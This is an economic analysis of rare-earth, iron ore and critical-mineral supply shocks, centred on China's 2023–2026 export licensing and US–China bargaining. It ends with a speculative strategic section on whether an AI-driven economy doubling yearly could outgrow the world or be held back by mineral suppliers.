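On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Later that month, traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan. At the time, China mined about 97% of the world's supply and provided about 90% of Japan's imports. Japan released the captain on 24 September. Shipments returned to normal in November, about two months after they stopped.

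It is not certain that there was an embargo. The Chinese government denied ordering one, and researchers who checked Japanese import records found no uniform fall. Traders described a halt to shipments of oxides, salts and pure metals, while alloys continued to arrive. Japanese firms held stocks, and no major industry shut down.

China's export quota, which applied to every foreign buyer, caused a longer disruption. The government had cut the quota by about 40% for 2010, and after the dispute buyers everywhere rushed to build stocks. By mid-2011 several rare earths cost ten times as much as they had in early 2010. Prices then fell almost as fast. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, who studied the episode in 2021, treat it as a case of markets adjusting to a political cut-off. Some Chinese exporters evaded the quota by smuggling, or by selling lightly processed alloys that it did not cover.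 Japanese glassmakers recycled their cerium polishing powder, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium. Some Japanese firms built magnet plants in China to be close to the material, which was a goal of Chinese industrial policy.

Japan set aside about 100 billion yen (then around $1.2 billion) for recycling, substitutes and foreign mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian firm that had a mine at home and was building a refinery in Malaysia. The money helped Lynas through the later price collapse, during which its American rival Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China abolished its export quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

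Japan now buys roughly 60% of its rare earths from China. It took Japan fifteen years, public money and a willing partner to cut its dependence by about a third. It remained almost wholly dependent on China for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, the hardest to replace, until 2025, when Lynas began to separate them in Malaysia. China now mines a smaller share of the world's rare earths than in 2010, but it still refines most of them, which is why the export controls it has imposed since 2023 have been effective.

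### China's iron ore

Japan and Germany were mature economies that lost a supply they already had. China after 2000 is the closest precedent for a country whose needs outgrow its own deposits. Its iron ore is plentiful but low-grade, so its steel mills turned to Australia and Brazil. China became the world's largest importer in 2003, with 148 million tonnes. Its imports then doubled about every three years, reaching 628 million tonnes in 2009.

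Miners could not expand that fast. China's average import price rose from about $33 a tonne in 2003 to $164 in 2011, and its import bill rose from about $5 billion to $112 billion, or from 0.3% to 1.5% of GDP. Models with a scarce input and a low elasticity predict such a rise in a resource's share of income. China's economy still grew around 10% a year.

Being the largest customer gave China little bargaining power at first. Steel mills and iron ore miners had long set one price a year. In 2009 the Chinese steel association held out for a larger price cut than Japanese and Korean mills had accepted, but hundreds of Chinese mills were competing for ore and kept buying at market prices. The miners abandoned annual contracts the following year.

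Australia and Brazil earned most of the money. Economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia estimated that the mining boom, which also included coal and gas, had raised real household income per person by about 13% by 2013. In Brazil, Vale became one of the most valuable mining companies in the world. Even so, buying the ore did not slow China's growth enough for either country to narrow the gap between their economies. China's economy was about three and a half times the size of Australia's in 2003 and about ten times its size in 2023.

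High prices eventually brought new supply. Fortescue, an Australian company founded in 2003, shipped its first ore in 2008. Larger expansions followed, and the price fell below $40 at the end of 2015, by which time Chinese demand had slowed.

In 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China responded with tariffs or unofficial bans on Australian barley, wine, coal, beef, timber, lobster and other goods, but not on iron ore, Australia's most valuable export. Australia was supplying about 60% of China's imported ore, far more than other exporters could have replaced. The Brazilian miner Vale was still recovering from a 2019 dam collapse that had forced it to close mines. A ban would have cut China's steel production during a construction boom. The ore price reached a record of about $230 a tonne in May 2021, and Australia's export earnings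 rose despite the sanctions. Australian coal and barley producers mostly found other buyers.

Australia also depended on China, because it had no other customer of that size. The Chinese government has since tried to use this. In 2022 it set up the China Mineral Resources Group, a state company that negotiates purchases for many mills at once so that they no longer bid against one another. In September 2025 the company reportedly told mills to stop buying one grade of ore from the Australian miner BHP while it and BHP argued over terms. It can put pressure on a single miner, but in its first years prices stayed around $100 a tonne, several times the cost of digging the ore at the largest Australian mines.

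China also paid for an alternative. Chinese firms own much of Simandou, a rich iron ore deposit in Guinea that could eventually ship 120 million tonnes a year, about a tenth of China's iron ore imports. The first cargo left in late 2025. The miner Rio Tinto obtained rights there in 1997, but disputes over ownership, changes of government and the need for a railway of about 600 kilometres delayed the project.

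### Months, years and decades

Moll and colleagues call the growth of flexibility over time the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry. A glassworks can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it can with time, as at least one German firm did.

| Time after the shortage begins | What buyers did | An economy growing 2.5% a year expands by | One doubling every year expands by |
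|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Used stocks, outbid other buyers, imported finished goods, shut the heaviest users | 1% | 41% |
| Five years | Opened known deposits, built terminals, redesigned magnets | 13% | 32 times |
| Fifteen years | Replaced vehicles and buildings, developed new technology and new regions | 45% | 33,000 times |

The cases fit this sequence loosely, because governments and prices changed the pace. Germany replaced its lost gas in one winter by buying from an existing world market. Japan was still short of dysprosium from independent suppliers after a decade, because there was hardly any world market for it.

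### Would buyers adapt in time if output doubled every year?

A fast-growing economy can run short of a material even if its supply is never cut. If output would otherwise double each year but the supply of some metal stays flat, after one year the economy has half the metal it needs, as it would after a 50% cut. Suppose the metal takes 1% of spending and the elasticity is 0.14, as inferred for German gas. Output then reaches about 1.8 times its starting level after one year, instead of 2. After two years it reaches about 2.1 times, instead of 4, and growth has almost stopped. An economy growing at 2.5% a year would lose less than 0.1% of its output after two years of flat supply.

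Some kinds of adjustment would be faster than in a slow economy, because old equipment would be less of an obstacle. If growth and replacement together renew about 7% of machines each year, a design that uses less copper takes around ten years to spread to half of them. If the stock of machines doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old, so a better design can reach half of the stock within a year. The savings that took American drivers and builders decades after 1973 would then depend mainly on how soon engineers had the design. AI researchers could shorten that wait too, although a new magnet or battery would still need testing.

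New mines are harder to speed up. Chinese ore imports doubled less than twice during Fortescue's first five years, but an economy that doubled every year would double five times in that period. Better technology elsewhere does not remove this limit. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that American productivity grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and would have grown by 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share of spending. Growth was lower because spending shifted towards industries that improved slowly. The same shift would slow a much faster-growing economy sooner if one of its inputs lagged behind.

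The expanding economy would also have fewer other buyers to outbid. The extra gas that Germany imported in its hard winter was less than 1% of what the world burned in those months. By contrast, a country that starts with a quarter of world copper use and doubles its use every year would need the world's entire present output after two years.

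## China's mineral export controls, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the Chinese government began restricting exports of minerals used in chips, largely in response to American limits on selling it advanced chips. Unlike Russia in 2022, it has seldom stopped shipments outright. Exporters must ask permission to sell, and buyers in some countries have found it much easier to get supplies than buyers in others.

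### From licences to a ban, and a pause

On 3 July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters would need a licence to sell gallium or germanium to any country. Days earlier, the Dutch government, under American pressure, had restricted sales of chip-making machines to China. The ministry extended its graphite licensing later that year, and in 2024 it began requiring licences for antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants.

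China's Ministry of Commerce went further on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In a notice reprinted in Guangxi News' *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), the ministry said it would in principle refuse to allow any sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed these Chinese goods on to American buyers.

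On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain them. In October it announced much wider controls, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two governments backed down when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025) reports that both agreed to suspend their latest restrictions for a year.

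When the one-year pause was due to end, China extended it by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October rules are now suspended until 10 January 2027. On 24 November the ministry also extended its suspension of the ban on critical mineral sales to the United States until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

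| Announced | Restriction | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| October 2023 | Wider licensing of graphite | In force |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony and superhard materials | In force |
| December 2024 | No sales of these materials (except graphite) to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | No sales of any "dual-use" goods, meaning those with civilian and military uses, to American military users | In force |
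| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and some goods made abroad | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 but did not agree to extend it. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, wanted faster and larger rare-earth shipments before any extension. Days later the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond.

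### How a licence works as leverage

The Chinese seller applies for the licence by sending the ministry the contract, a technical description of the goods and a certificate in which the foreign buyer names the final user and the purpose. Officials have 45 working days to decide and can ask for more information. In 2025 foreign firms complained that officials wanted details about customers and products that the firms considered trade secrets. Some American carmakers reportedly received licences that lasted only six months.

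Officials can therefore put pressure on a buyer without refusing any applications, since a few weeks' delay is enough to stop a factory that keeps little stock. They can also approve one country's applications faster than another's, and relax the controls when they get what they want.

*The rare-earth game* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, argues that China gains more by continuing to export while keeping the option to stop than it would from an embargo. An embargo works only once, because buyers then redesign their products and pay for new mines, as they did after China cut its export quotas in 2010. While shipments continue, most new mines outside China are unprofitable, and China can still threaten to cut off supply. Russia's experience with gas supports the argument, since Russia lost most of its leverage over Germany when it cut off deliveries.

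Not every delay is deliberate. In Trivium China's podcast *China's Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn't As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*, the geographer Jessica DiCarlo argues that provinces, local officials and firms also shape what China mines and ships, so the national government can't just turn supplies on and off. Greer similarly described some Chinese officials as keen to make the Busan deal work and others as "quite bureaucratic", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance* (2026).

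The October 2025 rules would have required foreign firms to get a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) lists what each notice covers. For most of the goods that needed this licence, the threshold was Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% of the product's value. A German motor manufacturer could have needed China's permission to sell a magnet to an American customer. The United States already had similar rules for foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

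Another notice barred Chinese citizens and firms from helping foreign mines, refineries and magnet plants without permission. That could have mattered more in the long run, because it would have slowed the construction of alternatives to Chinese suppliers. China suspended most of these rules before they took effect, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them abroad.

### Shipments, prices and stopped factories

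The licences of April 2025 quickly cut China's exports of rare-earth magnets, which fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer car in Chicago for a week that month for lack of magnets that normally cost a few dollars per car, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *For Critical Minerals, Money Isn’t the Problem. Commitment Is*. Ford sold about 194,000 Explorers in the United States in 2024, so at $40,000 each a week's production was worth about $150 million. The missing magnets were probably worth less than $20,000. Ford could make up some of the lost production later, which would reduce the loss, but it was still thousands of times the price of the magnets.

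Magnet exports recovered within a few months, though not to every country. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that China exported 33,200 tonnes of magnets in the six months after the Busan deal, more than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but that the United States received less than in any of those periods. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that European imports rebounded while American imports never returned to their 2024 level.

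American purchases of Chinese magnets have fallen but not collapsed. The United States received 22,600 tonnes between January 2023 and April 2026, or about 565 a month, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. Imports in August 2026 were 512 tonnes, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Licensing may not explain the whole drop, because American tariffs on Chinese goods may also have discouraged buyers.

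Imports of rare earths themselves have fallen much further than imports of magnets. According to an analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), rare earth imports are nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions. The United States has few factories that turn these materials into magnets, so it gets most of its dysprosium and terbium inside finished products. The fall therefore hurts the firms trying to build an independent magnet industry more than it hurts carmakers.

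Japan has fared worse than the United States on some materials. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military. Civilian supplies then fell too. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that in August, Chinese exports to Japan were down from a year earlier by 17% for magnets, 48% for rare-earth compounds and 95% for unwrought tungsten.

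The shortage of yttrium is the most extreme. Manufacturers use it in chip-making equipment and to protect the blades of gas turbines, which American data-centre builders already wait years to get. Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, reports a price of about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. The two prices were close before the controls. China's exports of yttrium oxide were about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. If that were all the yttrium foreign buyers could get, the price rise would imply an elasticity of about 0.2, similar to the figure inferred for German gas. But buyers also have stocks, few tonnes are traded, and an analyst Kern cites says nobody knows how much is in warehouses.

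Gallium reached a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. CSIS found little sign that Chinese sales to the United States had resumed, although China had suspended its ban on them five months earlier.

Higher prices benefited Chinese exporters, as the growth models predict when buyers have few substitutes. In the first ten months of 2026, China exported 8.7% less rare earth by weight than a year earlier but earned 46.4% more, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne rose 60%, though a change in the mix of materials may explain part of the rise. China still earned only $584 million, so little relative to its economy that losing the revenue would not deter it from cutting off a customer.

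Some material reached the United States by other routes. Between December 2024 and April 2025 it imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, but both had become large customers of China. Some traders also relabelled shipments. In May 2025 the Chinese government began a campaign against smuggling of restricted minerals, which suggests it thought the problem was significant. American buyers still paid more, because the middlemen took a share and risked prosecution in China.

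### What a gallium and germanium ban was expected to cost

In November 2024, weeks before China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States, USGS published an estimate of how a total Chinese export ban on the two metals would affect the American economy. Its economists first calculated how much supply the rest of the world would lose. They then modeled how higher prices would lead producers elsewhere to supply more and buyers to use less. Finally, they worked out which American industries would have to cut production and used input–output tables to trace the effect on those industries' suppliers and customers.

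The model's central estimate was a GDP loss of $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Gallium alone accounted for $3.1 billion, about 200 times what the United States paid for imported gallium metal in 2025. Makers of semiconductor devices would bear more than 40% of the total loss. In the model, the price of gallium rose by more than 150% and the price of germanium by about 26%.

The real price of gallium has risen further than that, although China banned sales only to the United States. The comparison isn't exact, because licensing also restricted sales to other countries and buyers may have hoarded, but it suggests that the market was tighter than the model assumed. Nobody has yet measured the actual loss of American output, which would be hard to detect at 0.01% of GDP.

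The USGS estimate of $3.4 billion is far below the $6.5 trillion a year that the IEA puts at risk from China's rare-earth controls, but the IEA's figure is an upper bound that allows for no adjustment. The USGS estimate covers two metals and one country, and counts only the output lost after prices have risen and users have economised. It is a better guide to the likely cost to the whole economy, while the IEA's figure is a better guide to how many companies would be alarmed.

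### Minerals in exchange for chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022 and has widened those controls several times since. Each country therefore depended on goods that the other exported only under license, and in 2025 they began to use these controls in negotiations.

The two countries first traded concessions in the summer. In May the United States accused China of delaying rare-earth licences it had promised to issue, and stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to restore supplies. In return, the United States agreed to keep its universities open to Chinese students, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The United States then lifted the software ban and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip it had blocked in April.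 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets.

At the end of September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China announced its October rules nine days later. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) concludes that China's restrictions forced the United States to delay the rule.

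| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Resumed sales of design software and the H20 | Resumed licensing of rare earths for civilian buyers |
| November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and port fees on Chinese ships for a year; cut tariffs by ten percentage points | Suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for a year; promised to buy soybeans |
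| November 2026 | Extended the suspensions by two months | Extended the suspensions by two months |

China and the United States both kept their older and more important controls. China never lifted the April 2025 licensing requirements, which cover the materials in shortest supply, and the United States still restricts the best chips and the machines that make them. The White House claimed in October 2025 that China would effectively eliminate its mineral controls, but after a May 2026 summit it said only that China would address shortages. Benchmark's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets this change as tacit acceptance of the licensing system.

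The truce has not stopped the United States from adding chip controls either. On 19 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meetings began, a new American rule took effect that requires licences for data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. So China has used its minerals to delay one set of restrictions and gain access to a weaker chip, but not to the best chips. Chinese regulators then discouraged their own firms from buying the weaker chip.

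### Stockpiles, price floors and public stakes

Governments that depend on Chinese minerals have responded mostly with money.

| Date | Buyer | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US Defense Department | $400 million for about 15% of MP Materials, the owner of the main American rare-earth mine, with a ten-year price floor |
| September 2025 | US defence stockpile | Up to $245 million of antimony from an American smelter |
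| October 2025 | United States and Australia | At least $1 billion each within six months, including support for a plant to produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year |
| December 2025 | European Union | €3 billion within a year for mining, refining and recycling |
| January 2026 | US Commerce Department | A proposed $1.6 billion in grants and loans for USA Rare Earth, in return for about a tenth of the company |
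| February 2026 | US Export–Import Bank and private investors | About $12 billion for Project Vault, a stockpile for civilian manufacturers |

The price floor protects against the falling prices that bankrupted Molycorp in 2015. Chinese producers can undersell a new mine elsewhere, so investors fear that prices will collapse as soon as the mine opens. The Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. If the market price were $60 and the company produced 2,500 tonnes a year, the government would pay it $125 million. That is cheap compared with a carmaker's losses in a long stoppage, but the government has to keep paying when supplies are plentiful and the need is least obvious.

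A supply chain can take ten years or more to rebuild, but one Congress cannot bind the next, which Homeland Security News Wire's article calls a commitment problem. The U.S. government's loan authority for critical minerals is already $100 billion. The United States has also signed more than 40 mineral agreements with allies under the second Trump administration, but most are not legally binding, according to Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS.

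Refining outside China has grown slowly so far. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia, according to IEA figures reported in Hindustan Times' *China’s lead in critical minerals*. MP Materials refined more than 2,500 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in 2025, a record for the United States. It plans to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028, more than the United States now imports directly from China. But that comparison excludes the magnets inside imported motors and appliances, and the plant will still need dysprosium and terbium.

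Yttrium will take longer. Lynas, the Australian company that Japan has supported since 2011, does not expect to produce any in Malaysia until 2028, and USA Rare Earth had only just delivered its first samples in November 2026. That month Trump said the United States would catch up with China on rare earths "within 10 months". But from January 2027 a Pentagon rule will bar American defence contractors from using magnets with any Chinese content, and they have asked for delays and waivers because no Western supplier can meet their needs.

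### What a much faster-growing buyer would face

Ford's stoppage came only weeks after the licences were introduced, which shows how quickly a shortage of a minor input can halt a large factory. The effect on the American economy as a whole was too small to stand out, and GDP kept growing through 2025. Yet the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule a month after issuing it. The controls gave China more leverage than the economic damage alone would explain, because the losses fell on carmakers and weapons manufacturers, whose complaints governments take seriously.

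The same controls might do far more harm to an economy whose output doubled every year. Such an economy grows by about 13% in the 45 working days that a licence can take, so the quantity a buyer applied for would be too small by the time the licence arrived. Chinese officials could leave the buyer with half of what it needed by approving last year's tonnage, and trade statistics would show normal shipments.

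Smuggling would also help less, because traders who can move a few thousand tonnes of antimony through Thailand could not keep up for long with a buyer whose needs doubled every year. That buyer might build refineries faster than Lynas or MP Materials has, if robots did the work and officials waived the permits. Events since 2023 have not tested this, because the buyers have been economies growing at ordinary rates, with human builders, and China has never cut all of them off at once.

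## Strategic analysis: do scarce inputs narrow a lead or reward their owners?

A leading country that feared being cut off might stop trading first. Davidson, writing for Forethought, asks whether the leader in AI could do this and still outgrow everyone else. His answer, which he calls speculative, starts with a disadvantage for the leader. Countries that trade freely benefit from one another's size, so if larger economies grow faster, so do larger trading blocs. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, withdrew while other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it.

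### More than half of world output

A country that produced more than half of world output could cut itself off from the rest of the world and still grow faster. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

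No country makes everything it needs, so ending trade would reduce output. Davidson illustrates this by supposing that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of the total would still have more than half. It might not need to end trade at all, because a government that could withstand the loss can insist on terms that preserve its lead. Davidson finds it especially plausible that the leader would withdraw gradually, so that its output never falls but grows more slowly for a while.

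The rest of the world could go on trading with itself, though, and might lose much less than the leader. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others' stayed the same, the leader would need more than three-quarters of total output beforehand to stay ahead. If it started with 70%, its output would drop to about 23% of the original total, against the others' 30%. If its output only halved, it would need more than two-thirds beforehand.

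The argument also depends on growth accelerating strongly. If every country's output doubles every year, a country with 60% of the total keeps 60%. On Forethought's curve, where the growth rate is proportional to output, a leader with 60% that was on course to double its output in a year would reach 75% in eighteen months, if it lost nothing by withdrawing. With a resource weight of 0.10 and a feedback from scale of 0.15, growth accelerates less, and the same gain would take about 18 years and 29 doublings, far more doublings than the planet has room for.

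A bloc might also fall apart. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Countries that mainly contribute ore would be most at risk, because the others could drop them after finding a substitute. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that AI might help its members make promises they could not break. A single country would not have this problem, since its government could stop a region from leaving.

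### What a head start is worth

A lead in time can make up for a smaller share. Binder observes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level, the leader loses about 1.6 doublings. If it then grows at its normal pace and its rival's output doesn't fall, it still produces 1.3 times as much as the rival. If both fall to a third, it still produces four times as much.

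These results change a lot with the doubling time. In the table, the leader starts two years ahead of a rival that grows at the same pace and is unaffected by the cut-off. During the cut-off, the leader produces a third of what its machines could make and invests the same share of output as before. Its idle machines restart when supplies return. Each lead is the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's.

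| Doubling time | Lead before the cut-off | Lead as it begins | Lead once supplies return after a year | How long the leader stays ahead during a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 22 months |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | Not at all |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Not at all |

With only a third of its output to invest from, the leader takes three years to make one year's progress. Each year of cut-off therefore shortens its head start by eight months, and a three-year cut-off cancels a two-year head start whatever the doubling time. Fast growth helps the leader recover from a single sudden loss, but not from the lack of something that takes a fixed number of years to replace. The threefold loss is only Davidson's illustration, and no cut-off since 1973 has caused a loss close to that size.

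One reader of Davidson's essay replied that even a small state could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. In the reader's example, Israel could sell software, drugs and films to everyone, spend the money on minerals, and be making advanced robots while larger countries were still converting their factories. The reader was unsure whether an embargo would work, since that depends on how much industry and raw material the state needs to get started.

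Israel would probably need a lot of scarce inputs to outgrow the rest of the world. It produces about 0.5% of world output, so its economy would have to double nearly eight times to overtake everyone else combined, even if they stood still. Solar panels covering all its land would let its electricity supply double only a little more than six times. It would then need another source, such as fusion reactors, or land abroad, where other governments would have a say. Eight doublings would take eight years at one a year, which would give other countries time to catch up in AI, but only eight months at one a month. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times could fall below three months so early.

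Davidson does a similar calculation for a single AI company. If it bought $1 trillion of machines and buildings, it would need nine doublings to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If its monopoly on the best AI lasted only nine more months, its machines would have to double every month. Davidson estimated about a year for the first doublings and originally thought the company would probably fall short, though he now thinks its chances are better.

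### Factories on other countries' soil

Davidson's main doubt about the leader is that its technology may spread. AI is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. American AI systems would therefore teach workers in German factories, for example, to make better robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, and it would be hard to stop others from learning how they worked.

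Who earned the money would depend on competition among the AI companies. A single American company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. If several competed, Davidson expects the German owners of the factories might keep most of it. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese AI. Foreign land and power are already attracting data centres, such as those planned in Abu Dhabi.

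The reader who wrote about Israel was not convinced that factories abroad would help the host countries, because European colonisers also built mines, railways and plantations on other people's soil. Davidson found the comparison disturbing, but pointed out that Germany could tax whatever foreigners produced there.

They also disagreed about copying. The reader argued that people leak and reverse-engineer technology at human speed, so if the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than normal, copies would be obsolete before anyone could make them. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, at least for countries with access to good AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the leader would sell its best systems or keep them at home.

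A company can be as hard to replace as a mine. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested that it could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and work with the next one. The reader thought the leader could hire away ASML's staff and buy from its suppliers, but Davidson expected that to take many months, which the leader might not have.

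### Where a supplier's power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in 1945 in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it, and the side that would lose less has the power. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites Hirschman on how such unequal dependence can be used for coercion. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses a model of sanctions to estimate each country's power over every other, and examines how much of it comes from economic size.

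A fast-growing buyer benefits from its size because exporters come to depend on it. Suppose it takes 40% of a country's ore, and its purchases double three times while other customers buy the same as before. It then takes 84%, and the exporter has no other customer of comparable size. Australia is in a similar position with its iron ore. But the buyer's need for the ore has also grown eightfold, so both sides would lose more from a break in trade.

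In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Payments, data and goods often pass through a few hubs. Farrell and Newman argue that a government with authority over a hub can deny adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, discusses their theory alongside the chip industry, where single suppliers dominate some stages. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, connects it with Russian gas and battery mineral processing. China's mineral licences have both effects, since officials can refuse a shipment and learn from each application who uses the metal and for what.

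*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a government combines several relationships into one threat. Suppose a buyer could gain $12 million by cheating a supplier whose future trade is worth $10 million to the buyer. The buyer would cheat, so the supplier won't sell to it. If a second supplier, also worth $10 million, would cut the buyer off as well, cheating would cost the buyer $20 million and the first supplier could sell safely. A government that can make both suppliers act together makes this trade possible and can ask for part of the gains, as money or as a political concession.

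This power is limited because the target complies only as long as refusing would hurt it more. Clayton and colleagues find that the best inputs for making threats, such as rare earths, oil and gas, are widely used, add a lot of value for the buyer and have poor substitutes. A leader in AI could also combine threats by withholding AI services, chips and access to its market from a country that withheld ore. The United States and China used this sort of pressure on each other in their 2025 dispute.

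### When a supplier gains

An exporter that wants money does best if its customer keeps growing, while a rival government may accept lost revenue to stop that growth. The same deposit could therefore make one owner rich and let another narrow the leader's lead.

In either case the supplier needs a large share of the market. A country that sells a tenth of the world's copper can't demand much on its own, because a buyer can absorb the loss of a tenth of its supply much more easily than the loss of half. Substitution must also be slow compared with the buyer's growth. A substitute that takes two years to develop leaves the supplier with far more power over an economy that doubles every year than over one that grows slowly.

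Suppliers that restrict output together have to stay united. In the growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, halving the supply raised revenue by about 80%. If ten equal sellers agreed to do this and one then went back to full production, its revenue would rise by a further 70% or so, and the other nine's would fall by about a sixth. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its oil output by about two-thirds to support the price while other producers exceeded their quotas. It then gave up, and the price roughly halved in 1986. The Chinese government has less of this problem, because it has authority over most of the world's rare-earth and gallium refineries.

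Finally, the supplier must need the leader's AI less than the leader needs the supplier's input. Suppose an exporter loses access to AI that would have doubled its output every year, and grows at 2.5% a year instead. After three years its economy is about a seventh of the size it could have been. Few governments would accept that for long. But if the exporter could switch to a competing AI that left it only six months behind, its output would be just 30% lower. Competition between American and Chinese AI companies therefore strengthens mine owners everywhere. A leader with a monopoly on advanced AI would have much less to fear from them.

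Owners must also decide whether to sell now or wait. If machines double every year, an owner who sells ore today and buys machines will have about twice as many machines next year. Holding the ore for that year is more profitable only if its price more than doubles. Suppliers would therefore have a strong reason to sell if the leader let them invest in its industry, and a reason to wait if it kept them out.

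### Stockpiles, substitutes and foreign mines

Stockpiles work best against a short cut-off of a cheap material such as gallium. If its economy doubled every year, the United States would need to stockpile about 12 million tonnes of copper to last three years without imports. That is half of what the world mines in a year, and buying that much would itself cause a shortage.

A country could also limit its imports in advance. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a rival that can threaten a trade crisis to win concessions. The buyer can prevent this by adopting a target for its trade balance in strategic goods that is just strict enough to remove the rival's reason to make the threat. The model assumes that factories and buyers have had time to adapt to the policy. A country whose needs doubled every year would have to keep raising its domestic output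 to keep imports at the same fraction of use.

If the search for a substitute is the slow part, AI might remove the dependence by finding one. It could search through far more candidate materials than human chemists can, and the supplier might lower its price as soon as it believed a substitute was close. But the search often isn't the slow part, since engineers must test a new magnet or chip material for reliability, and factories must change their equipment to use it. Substitutes also require inputs of their own, as aluminium requires electricity.

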